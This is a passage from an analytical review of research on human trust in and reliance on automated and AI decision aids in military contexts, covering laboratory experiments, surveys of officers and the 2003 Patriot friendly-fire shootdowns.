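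The pilots used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, and their trust ratings did not predict how much they used it. Workload predicted whether they accepted a prompt, with ratings averaging 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. This supports the view that operators under pressure take help when a system offers it. However, the prompts appeared only when a pilot was already doing badly, and poor performance may also have influenced the response.

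The pilots may still have responded to errors. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and five minutes may be too short to tell 70% reliability from 90%. The laboratory also varied reliability by adjusting the automation's response times and performance limits, so the less reliable version may have seemed sluggish more than wrong. Greater use of the automation was associated with higher task scores, by about one point for each additional 10% of the time. The study did not record how the pilots' behavior changed after a single failure, and it did not vary a deadline.

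### A robot that failed before a timed emergency

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, observed people after a robot failed. Online participants had to find their way out of two simulated mazes that resembled offices, and before each one they chose whether to follow a guide robot. In the first maze, the robot led them straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, took a winding route of about 90 seconds, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

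In one version, 106 participants could earn a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. In the other, 129 participants imagined an emergency and "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table rows after the first cover the people who had followed the robot in the first maze. In each version, 30 of them had good guidance and 60 had poor guidance.

| | Bonus version | Emergency version |
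|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot for the first maze | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| Chose it again after good guidance | 83% | 97% |
| Chose it again after poor guidance | 70% | about 50% |
| Said they trusted it after good guidance | 80% | 90% |
| Said they trusted it after poor guidance | 40% | 35% |

After poor guidance, trust fell by 53% in both versions. In the emergency, half the participants abandoned the robot. In the bonus version, most chose it again, including many who said they did not trust it, and the difference in use between participants given good and poor guidance was not statistically significant. Reported trust would have predicted behaviour fairly well in the emergency but badly in the bonus version, where only a dollar was at stake.

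The emergency result seems to support the prediction that operators unsettled by an error return to their own judgement, but both versions had a time limit, so neither shows what the same people would have done without one. The versions also differed in the story, the robot's appearance and the consequence of being late. The higher imagined stakes may explain the result better than the time limit, particularly as people in the emergency version were already more reluctant to use the robot for the first maze. Some said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine.

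The timing of the choice matters even more. Participants decided whether to follow the robot before the clock started, when they could think about its failure for as long as they liked. In the evidence-accumulation model, their threshold was still high when they chose. An air-defence crew must make the equivalent choice while a track is already approaching, as the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* did before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

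Abandoning the robot was probably the right decision. Before the experiment, Robinette and colleagues told the emergency group that about half of people survived without a robot and that people with a bad one usually did not. A participant whose robot had just failed knew nothing else about it, so that one failure was strong evidence of a bad robot. The robot always performed the same in the second maze as in the first, so participants who gave it another chance got poor guidance again. The operator in the jamming example, by contrast, had good reason to expect 87% reliability before the first error and could reasonably overlook that error.

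In their comments, they gave different reasons for doing so. Some thought poor guidance was still better than none, some expected the robot to improve, and many were simply curious. A few had not realised that it had performed badly, so the error had not violated their trust. Whether the robot wandered or stopped in the wrong place made no significant difference to trust or use in either version.

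The researchers also chose failures that were easy to recognise. In pilot tests, they had tried robots that circled an obstacle, went round a large loop, hit a wall repeatedly or searched everywhere except where the exit was. They dropped all four because participants took too long to notice the failure or did not understand what had happened. Some followed the searching robot for more than 15 minutes. The main experiment is therefore better evidence about people who know that a robot has failed than about people who are still following one that is failing.

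Later work at Georgia Tech suggests that reliance is also hardest to predict after an error. *Human-Robot Trust in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* describes a computational model that could predict whether people would take a robot's advice in time-sensitive tasks, including simulated driving. The model performed worse once the robot made mistakes. If a system used such a model to decide when to warn an operator against relying on it, the warnings would be least dependable after an error, when they would be most useful.

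## Do military personnel rely on AI differently from civilians?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers. Soldiers differ from them in training and in the possible consequences of a mistake, so findings about civilians may not apply to soldiers. Soldiers could rely on AI more than civilians do, or less. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, suggest that officers might follow wrong advice more readily than civilians because they have to decide quickly, know their own limits and often lack technical knowledge of AI. But officers also learn to use military technology responsibly, and anyone who expects to depend on a system in combat has good reason to learn its faults.

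### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested these ideas on 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's future officers. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations and earned a tiny bonus mark for taking part. The study compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. Everyone in this comparison group was 25 or under and had some university education.

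Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice trials with feedback, they classified ten aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and the pictures partly or wholly hid some features. On most trials, they then read a line that gave advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and described that adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They could then keep or change their answer.

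The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice would be right, without using a working AI. The advice was therefore no more accurate than a coin toss, however well tested the adviser was said to be. They counted errors only on the five easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the count | 516 | 1,592 |
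| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets therefore followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues also concluded that both groups rejected right advice about equally often, although they had predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion. The evidence for that conclusion is much weaker because of how they counted the trials.

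### What the percentages measure

The 516 and 1,592 trials appear to be all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier trials each should have produced about 524 such trials, and 702 members of the public about 1,560. Both are close to the reported figures. Only about half of these trials had wrong advice. If only those trials are counted, cadets followed wrong advice about 7.8% of the time and the public about 18.0%.

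The adjusted estimates cover only the 870 trials in which the AI's advice was wrong. They come from a regression that controlled for participants' age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes towards it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The adjustment itself changed little. The estimates are about twice the raw percentages almost entirely because they exclude trials with correct advice.

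The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If the advice was correct in half of the cadets' 516 trials, cadets "rejected" it in 229 of about 258, or 89%. That rate seems implausibly high, so the count probably includes trials where the cadet's first answer was already correct and the advice agreed with it.

If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice trials, the advice would have confirmed a right answer in about 199 of the 258 trials and could have corrected a mistake in the other 59. Cadets switched to the right answer in about 29 trials, so they would have rejected the advice in about half of the trials where it could have corrected them. This estimate is rough because the timed aircraft may have been harder than the practice ones.

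Counting this way also makes accurate people look averse to algorithms, since someone whose first answer is right has no reason to switch. If cadets were better at the task than the public, the nearly equal figures of 44.4% and 45.1% could hide a difference in how well the two groups used good advice. Measuring relative AI reliance, which counts only cases where a wrong first answer is followed by right advice, would show whether there was such a difference. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are sure of it rather than because they distrust the AI.

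The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. An air-defence crew risks missing a threat that its display fails to flag, and the West Point result does not show how cadets would handle that risk.

### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that education at West Point helps cadets judge when to rely on AI. Cadets knew more about AI than the public did, with average knowledge scores of 0.53 and 0.27 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. But in the regression, participants' background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after adjusting for it. The regression therefore does not show that knowledge of AI, as measured here, explains the cadets' advantage.

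A regression of this kind could miss the effect if reliance does not rise or fall steadily with knowledge, and Horowitz and Kahn (2023) argued in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that it does not. Their experiment, published in a journal in 2024, gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the 702 members of the public in the West Point comparison. Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. They predicted that people with no background in AI would be wary of it, people with a little would rely on it too much, and people with a lot would rely on it about the right amount.

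The results broadly followed this curve. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Reliance also varied with task difficulty, general trust in AI, and how competent the adviser was said to be.

If the curve holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them worse at using AI by replacing their initial wariness with misplaced confidence. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background, and probably in other ways too, rather than teaching anyone about AI. The upper end of the curve also provides little evidence about knowledge, because only 25 of the 9,000 adults answered both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets, and the index gave more weight to familiarity with AI and experience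 of using it.

Skill at the task is another possible explanation, since people who can classify aircraft well on their own need advice less. In the practice trials, cadets classified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about what guessing would achieve. The regression adjusted for practice scores, but five trials are too few to measure skill well. Someone who gets 75% right in the long run will score three or fewer out of five more than a third of the time.

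The cadets also all attended one American academy and took the test in 2025, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and took it in 2022, before chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on the date and that most people's knowledge of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is true, but the date could still affect people's readiness to believe the adviser. American civilians of the same age, tested in the same month, would have made a much better comparison.

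The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the result, because the study it reports on did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Officers who graduated without AI training, and sergeants who operate radars, might behave more like the public.

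Cadets differed from the public in one way that training might explain. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the public (11.7% against 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. The paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the ratios are more informative than the rates.

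Considering test results is sensible when they are honestly reported. In this experiment, however, calling an adviser "extensively tested" had no bearing on how often its advice was wrong. Operators in the field usually have to take the supplier's or their headquarters' word for how well a system has performed. The cadets' attention to test results would protect them from a system with disclosed weaknesses, but could lead them to overtrust one with an inflated record.

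Professional experience may also affect reliance differently from knowledge of AI. Hood (2023), in a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, reported a controlled study in which self-described non-experts were more likely to accept an AI agent's recommendations when the agent presented them differently each time. Experienced professionals worked more accurately when the recommendations were easier to explain, but self-described experts were still reluctant to engage with the more sophisticated algorithms. Expertise can thus protect people from bad advice but also make them slow to accept useful help.

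### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a military AI decision support system for targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong evidence of aversion to the system's advice, especially when a strike would do great harm to civilians. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion.

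*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants in the study behind this finding were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the gap, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations. He gives the direction of the differences but not their size, so the size of the aversion can't be compared with that of the effects at West Point.

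The study uses "aversion" to mean a preference for one source over another, which is not quite the same as rejecting advice that would have given better results. People can trust software less than they trust a colleague and still trust it too much. Suppose that 40 out of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and that participants approve 70 when human officers supply the information and 60 when the software does. They are averse to the software compared with the officers, but at least 20 of the 60 strikes they approve on its advice are unjustified.

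For the same reason, closing the gap does not necessarily improve decisions. In the example, explanations that raised approval from 60 strikes to 70 would remove the aversion, but the ten additional strikes could all be unjustified. The abstract also reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations, which is more encouraging than a higher approval rate alone.

Aversion could grow with civilian harm even if participants had no particular dislike of machines. Let *p* be the probability that the target is genuine, *G* the military value of destroying a genuine target, and *C* the harm the strike does to civilians whether or not the target is genuine. Legal limits aside, if *G* and *C* are on the same scale, the strike is worth approving only when *p* × *G* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*G*.

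Suppose a participant believes that intelligence officers are right 90% of the time and the software 80%. If *C* is half of *G*, the probability needed is 50%, so the participant approves strikes recommended by either source. If *C* is 85% of *G*, the probability needed is 85%, so the participant approves only strikes that the officers recommend. The same 10-point difference in believed accuracy would then determine whether the participant approves high-harm strikes, without affecting low-harm ones.

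Accountability is another possible explanation. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the plan for this research, describes two possibilities, that personnel would defer to AI because it seemed objective, or that they would prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and gaps in accountability. If a strike kills many civilians, an officer who acted on a colleague's assessment can share the responsibility with that colleague, but one who acted on software may have to bear it alone. The results are consistent with both explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to vary who is held responsible for a mistake while keeping the accuracy of the two sources the same.

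### What officers say they trust

Expected harm to civilians also has a strong effect on stated trust. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most aged between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a military AI that the army was using in a large war. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, and the number of civilian deaths. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

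Civilian deaths affected trust more than any other feature. Going from the lowest number of deaths to the highest reduced the average rating by 0.31, to 0.47. Officers gave the most precise systems an average rating of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the least precise. Systems that shared control with people averaged 0.68, compared with 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when some form of regulation applied. Whether the AI operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference.

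Some officers' comments suggest that they would doubt AI whatever its record. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it would be a large part of the military's future. Another wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable. An earlier survey of cadets, by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, found similarly mixed views. According to Kahn and colleagues, some of those cadets trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how the armed forces should use and oversee it.

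Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology, but the survey recorded only what officers said. None of them received or had to act on advice from an AI. The questions also concerned decisions at the highest levels of command, and Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that come with a crisis.

The West Point experiment shows that a general trust score can predict behaviour poorly. Cadets averaged 0.61 on the researchers' index of trust in AI and the public 0.59, yet cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Their answers to particular questions differed more. Among the public, the share who thought AI more accurate than humans exceeded the share who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 6.9 points. Cadets were also more likely both to find AI exciting and to think it dangerous, and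 such opposite answers largely cancel out in a single score.

### Do the results conflict?

The studies measured different things, which may be why their results seem hard to reconcile. West Point cadets treated AI and human advisers almost alike, Israeli personnel preferred human advisers, and civilians in the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues followed a robot's random advice more often than not.

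| Study | Participants | Source of advice | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | US cadets (2025), public in nine countries (2022) | A line of text from an "AI" or a "human analyst" | Whether people changed their answer |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries (2022) | The same | Whether people changed their answer |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel (published 2026) | Replica targeting software or human intelligence officers | Whether people approved a strike |
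| Lushenko | US war-college officers (2023) | None: descriptions of military AI | Stated trust |

The findings about military personnel are compatible. Cadets rarely abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, and Israeli personnel were less willing to kill on advice from a machine than on advice from a person. Nothing happened to cadets who misidentified an aircraft, even in the story, so they had little reason to let a small doubt about AI affect their answers. But in the strike scenarios, the same doubt could determine whether many civilians died.

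These findings are harder to reconcile with Holbrook's experiments, which also concerned drone strikes that could kill civilians. Neither group could verify the target for themselves, but they had different alternatives to the machine. Holbrook's participants compared the robot's opinion with their own faint memory of a picture. Some Israeli personnel judged information from software, while others judged information from trained intelligence officers. People may well prefer a machine to their own guess but a professional to a machine. The two studies also drew on different populations, so military training could explain part of the difference, but neither tested that directly.

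Reliance also depends on how easily people can check the advice. Cadets could check the easier aircraft against a guide, so they had little reason to care who the adviser was. Operators can't check a targeting recommendation based on intercepted calls or location data in this way unless the software shows its evidence. More detailed information may have removed the Israeli participants' preference for human sources because it let them assess the evidence itself, so they no longer had to judge it by its source.

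Participants may also behave differently in a survey than on duty. They knew that researchers were studying them, and some may have been more cautious than they would be at work. They also had no commander asking for more targets. As an illustration, Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds a hundred targets a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day. With more than 180 times as many targets, the same staff would have less than 1% of the time to examine each one. At that pace, even personnel who dislike AI advice could end up approving it with little scrutiny.

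Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, they will make mistakes even if they are unbiased. An experiment that leaves each participant free to accept or reject advice cannot detect this effect. The result from Israel is therefore good evidence against the claim that military personnel naturally defer to machines, but weaker evidence that a targeting unit would reject bad recommendations.

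### Reliance before anyone discovers an error

The main limit of all these studies is that they measured reliance or trust before participants learned that the system had made a mistake. Cadets who followed wrong advice saw it as ordinary advice, so it did not violate their trust. Lushenko's officers read about civilian deaths, but as one feature of a system they had never used, and the descriptions did not present the deaths as errors. A Dutch experiment, by contrast, compared soldiers and civilians after they received wrong advice.

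Initial reliance on AI does not show whether cadets or the public will respond better to a trust violation. Cadets expected less of AI than the public did, so an error might disappoint them less. But they also gave more weight to claims about testing, so a glaring mistake by a supposedly well-tested system might weaken their trust in both the system and such claims.

Under Guo and Yang's formula, a warier operator could stop using a system after a failure that a more trusting operator would tolerate. In the earlier example, one failure lowered an operator's trust from 0.80 to 0.57. An equally experienced but warier operator who started at 0.60 would fall to 0.43 (from 6/10 to 6/14). If both operators' confidence in their own judgement is 0.50, the trusting operator keeps using the system and the wary one stops, even though the wary operator's trust fell by less. When the system is still more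 accurate than the operators, the caution that protected the wary operator from bad advice now leads to disuse.

Researchers could test this with a small change to the West Point task. After each trial, they could tell participants whether the advice had been right, then record how cadets and civilians treated the next piece of advice from the same source.

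## How did air-defence crews respond when their systems failed?

Something like that test happened by accident in Iraq in 2003. On the night of 22 March, a US Army Patriot air-defence crew shot down a British Tornado jet that the system's software had labelled an enemy missile. Other crews had to keep using the same software, and ten days later Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootings killed three airmen. Nobody measured the crews' trust before or after, so the evidence consists of what the crews and their commanders did and what investigators and reporters learned later.

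### What Patriot decides and what it leaves to the crew

Two soldiers run a Patriot battery's part of an air battle from a truck-mounted control station. The radar tracks each object in the sky, and the computer compares its speed, height, angle of descent and other features with stored criteria. The computer may label the object an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The battery can also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Missiles don't reply, so the software counts the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile, even if the cause is a broken transponder.

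*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. If the system mislabels a friendly aircraft as hostile and the crew does nothing, it will fire on the aircraft only in automatic mode.

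Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it is much more likely to misidentify a target. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, official guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to direct each step. Hawley writes that after the war the Army was too pleased with the results, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and began to rely too heavily on the automatic mode.

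### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shooting is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

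The Board found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, which might not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. The airmen relied on the absence of a warning and had no reason to doubt it. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but lacked the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The Board thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the battery's crew to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

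Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Board put it at about one minute. FlightGlobal gives less than a minute and adds that the operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to monitor. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from when the aircraft was labelled a missile to its destruction, which could include time spent on identification and the interceptor's flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives under ten seconds, but in a sentence about ballistic missiles, and the Tornado was not labelled as one. The Board's figure is the best supported because the Board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

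A minute was long enough for the crew to check the system's label by waiting. According to the Board, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. Waiting was also risky, because if the missile had been real, the crew might have lost their radar or their lives.

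### The next ten days

Commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a second look at each target. The order limited the system regardless of what individual operators thought of it.

At least one crew went on relying on the automation. On 24 March, a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar, as AP reported the next day. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and the system had identified the aircraft as an enemy. Nobody was hurt. It is unclear whether this crew knew about the Tornado or had received the standby order.

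Other crews had doubted the system since before the war. In *Blue On Blue*, a report for a Texas television station, Riggs (2004) described a Patriot battalion he had travelled with as an embedded journalist. In Kuwait, he saw missile symbols appear for friendly aircraft and for missiles that did not exist. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. An officer wrote daily reports about the false tracks. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative, whose colleague could not reproduce the fault for training.

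These soldiers had seen the system fail repeatedly and could not find out why. On 20 March, a neighbouring battery shot down the first real Iraqi missile. One of its soldiers later told Riggs that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real, but his doubt did not stop the battery from firing.

### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning from central Iraq to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings about what happened next. One Patriot battery reported a jet to the battalion's command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre marked it as one. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, detected the jet too and concluded that it was a missile heading for the battery's position. Each report made the operators at the other sites more confident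 that the jet was a missile.

According to Central Command's summary, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley describes something closer to an accident. The tactical director, who was in charge at the centre, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director had either forgotten or never known, so the first available launcher fired. Riggs's sources also describe an order to ready the launchers, followed by an automatic launch, although they mention "orders to launch" at another battery. Hawley's version better explains why a safeguard introduced ten days earlier failed.

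In semi-automatic mode, the director could have readied the launchers and an operator would still have had to authorise the shot. With the software on automatic, readying a launcher authorised the shot. The standby order had given commanders a second look before anyone readied a launcher, but readying one did not look like a decision to fire, even though it was the last decision a human would make.

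The accounts also differ about the target, though in both the operators believed they were looking at a missile. In Central Command's version, they mistook the aircraft for one. Hawley writes that radar interference had created a false missile track, and that the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile, homed in on the nearby F/A-18. If he is right, a crew could have identified every aircraft in the area correctly and still caused the shooting.

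They could have pressed one tab to see whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. But Riggs's sources say that the interceptors launched before anyone could read the data.

### Why did the first shooting not prevent the second?

Some crews did not hear the Tornado shootdown described as a Patriot failure. Echo Battery, which later fired on the F/A-18, first heard that the two dead airmen were to blame. Press reports then said the airmen had failed to switch on their IFF, a claim the British inquiry later rejected. These reports gave crews who believed them a reason to think worse of other pilots, but not of their own software.

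The two errors also involved different labels. Patriot units in Iraq fired at eleven targets. One was the Tornado, which the system had labelled an anti-radiation missile. The other ten were labelled ballistic missiles, and nine of them were real. A crew that drew a precise lesson from the Tornado would have become wary of the anti-radiation label and kept trusting the ballistic-missile label, much as the fighter pilots in the simulator study distrusted only the drone that lagged behind. That is usually a sensible response to an error, but it would not have protected against the next one, which came under the ballistic-missile label despite its better record.

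Warnings about that label were not passed on. An Army report quoted by Riggs, which reached the internet by mistake, shows that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. The units supporting the Marines in Kuwait never received this information. Hawley's 2007 report adds that a series of operational tests had already revealed the classification errors, but the Army did not fully fix them or build them into training. Aircrews knew the least. The F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had written to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries", but only because he had heard about the Tornado.

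Hawley attributes the shootings mainly to misplaced trust. The Army's own inquiry described a culture of trusting the system without question, and the general who commissioned Hawley's study in 2004 complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". This description suits the Army as an institution, since it decided how to train its crews and which faults to tell them about, but it is a poorer fit for the soldiers whom Riggs met. He reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200, only about 4% of the missile symbols were real (9 out of 209), yet nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct. The comparison is rough because many of the false tracks appeared before the war, when nobody expected to fire immediately, but it suggests that people were rejecting most of the system's false alarms.

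This selectivity may have made the F/A-18 harder to recognise as another false alarm. Riggs's sources say its symbol looked like a highly credible missile and unlike any false track they had seen. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo Battery, and several batteries were tracking it. Operators who had learned to dismiss the usual false tracks would have taken these differences as evidence that this one was real.

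The agreement between batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and the same software, and they exchanged their conclusions. Interference or a flawed rule could affect all of them. An operator who distrusted one battery's display might reasonably have felt reassured when three agreed, unless someone had explained that all three could be wrong for the same reason.

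The crews also had strong reasons to fear letting a missile through. Intelligence briefings had predicted missiles with chemical warheads in that part of Iraq. In the war's eleven engagements, 82% of the targets were hostile. Under the firing rule given earlier, an operator who knew only that figure should have fired unless shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable rate, and no crew could have calculated it at the time. But with a rate that high, an operator could doubt the system and still rationally fire.

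### Who stopped relying on the system?

The clearest examples of operators who stopped relying on the system come after the missiles hit White's aircraft. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles farther south, then saw the second F/A-18's symbol change to a missile on its screen. According to Riggs, its officers held their fire despite orders to launch and examined the flight data. The next day, Echo Battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to shoot, but the officers in charge of its air battle did not trust the system enough to fire. Riggs's sources believed that the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft.

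The second case looks like the response that the experiments in earlier sections tried to produce, in which people see a system fail badly and then disregard its next warning. Disregarding the warning also appears to have been the right decision. But Riggs had left the battery before the F/A-18 was shot down, and he relied on unnamed Army sources for both cases. The table lists both cases alongside the changes that commanders made.

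| When (2003) | Who acted | What they did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 22 March | Commanders | Put launchers on standby | The order applied to operators whether or not they had lost trust |
| 2 April | Alpha Battery's officers | Held fire on the second F/A-18 | They were farther away and had more time to check |
| 3 April | Echo Battery's officers | Took no action on 15 missile tracks | So many missiles at once may have looked implausible, even to someone who trusted the system |
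| After 2 April | The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations | Withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence | Operators had no choice |

The last two rows may overlap. Hawley does not give the date of the Air Force's decision, but Riggs says that Echo still had authority to fire on 3 April. Unless new orders had already reached the battery and it was obeying them, its restraint is the best evidence from the war that a violation changed what operators did.

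The laboratory studies suggest another explanation for Alpha's restraint. Its officers had the same software as Echo's and saw a similar missile symbol, but they had time to look at the data behind it. They may have trusted the system no less than Echo's crew had a few minutes earlier. For the same reason, Echo's launch does not prove that its crew trusted the system completely, particularly if the launch was automatic.

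Patriot fired no more missiles during the campaign after the Air Force's decision, so reliance, measured by launches, fell to zero. This drop doesn't show whether soldiers trusted the system, because they would have held fire under the new rules whether or not they believed the symbols on their screens.

Better records might have separated these possibilities, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. Hawley's team reconstructed the events in 2004 from documents, interviews with knowledgeable people and observation of training. By then, people knew the outcome, and some had reason to describe their part carefully. An Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors, which Hawley thought unfair, although Central Command eventually said that nobody would be disciplined. Hawley has an interest too, because his explanation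 vindicates a warning he gave the Army about the automatic mode in 1992. The tests and the British inquiry support much of his explanation, but neither measured how much individual operators trusted the display.

### Control and training after the war

The Air Force's decision prevented further mistakes but made it harder for Patriot to defend against ballistic missiles. A battery now needed specific permission for each shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives before the battery can obtain it. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. If Iraq had, the rule might have turned a justified loss of trust into disuse of a system that had performed well against real missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

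The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Department of Defense, rated Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged nine enemy missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. Friendly aircraft must have come under Patriot's radars millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to kill someone eventually. The Board concluded that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but not these conditions. It recommended giving operators more control, repairing the encrypted IFF and improving how air-defence systems share information.

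An early Army briefing had gone further, recommending that Patriot be operated manually and that batteries not fight on their own, Government Executive reported in July 2003. The briefing also noted that officers had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. Switching to manual control would therefore have left more decisions to officers who were out of practice.

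The Army did change how it used Patriot. Hawley's 2007 report describes new software and a plan to move the decision to fire from the two soldiers in the truck to a larger team at battalion headquarters, which would have a better picture of the airspace. By 2017, Hawley reported, the Army had accepted that the system was sometimes wrong and had added checks to the chain of decisions. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's labels. But training was hardly longer overall, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert.

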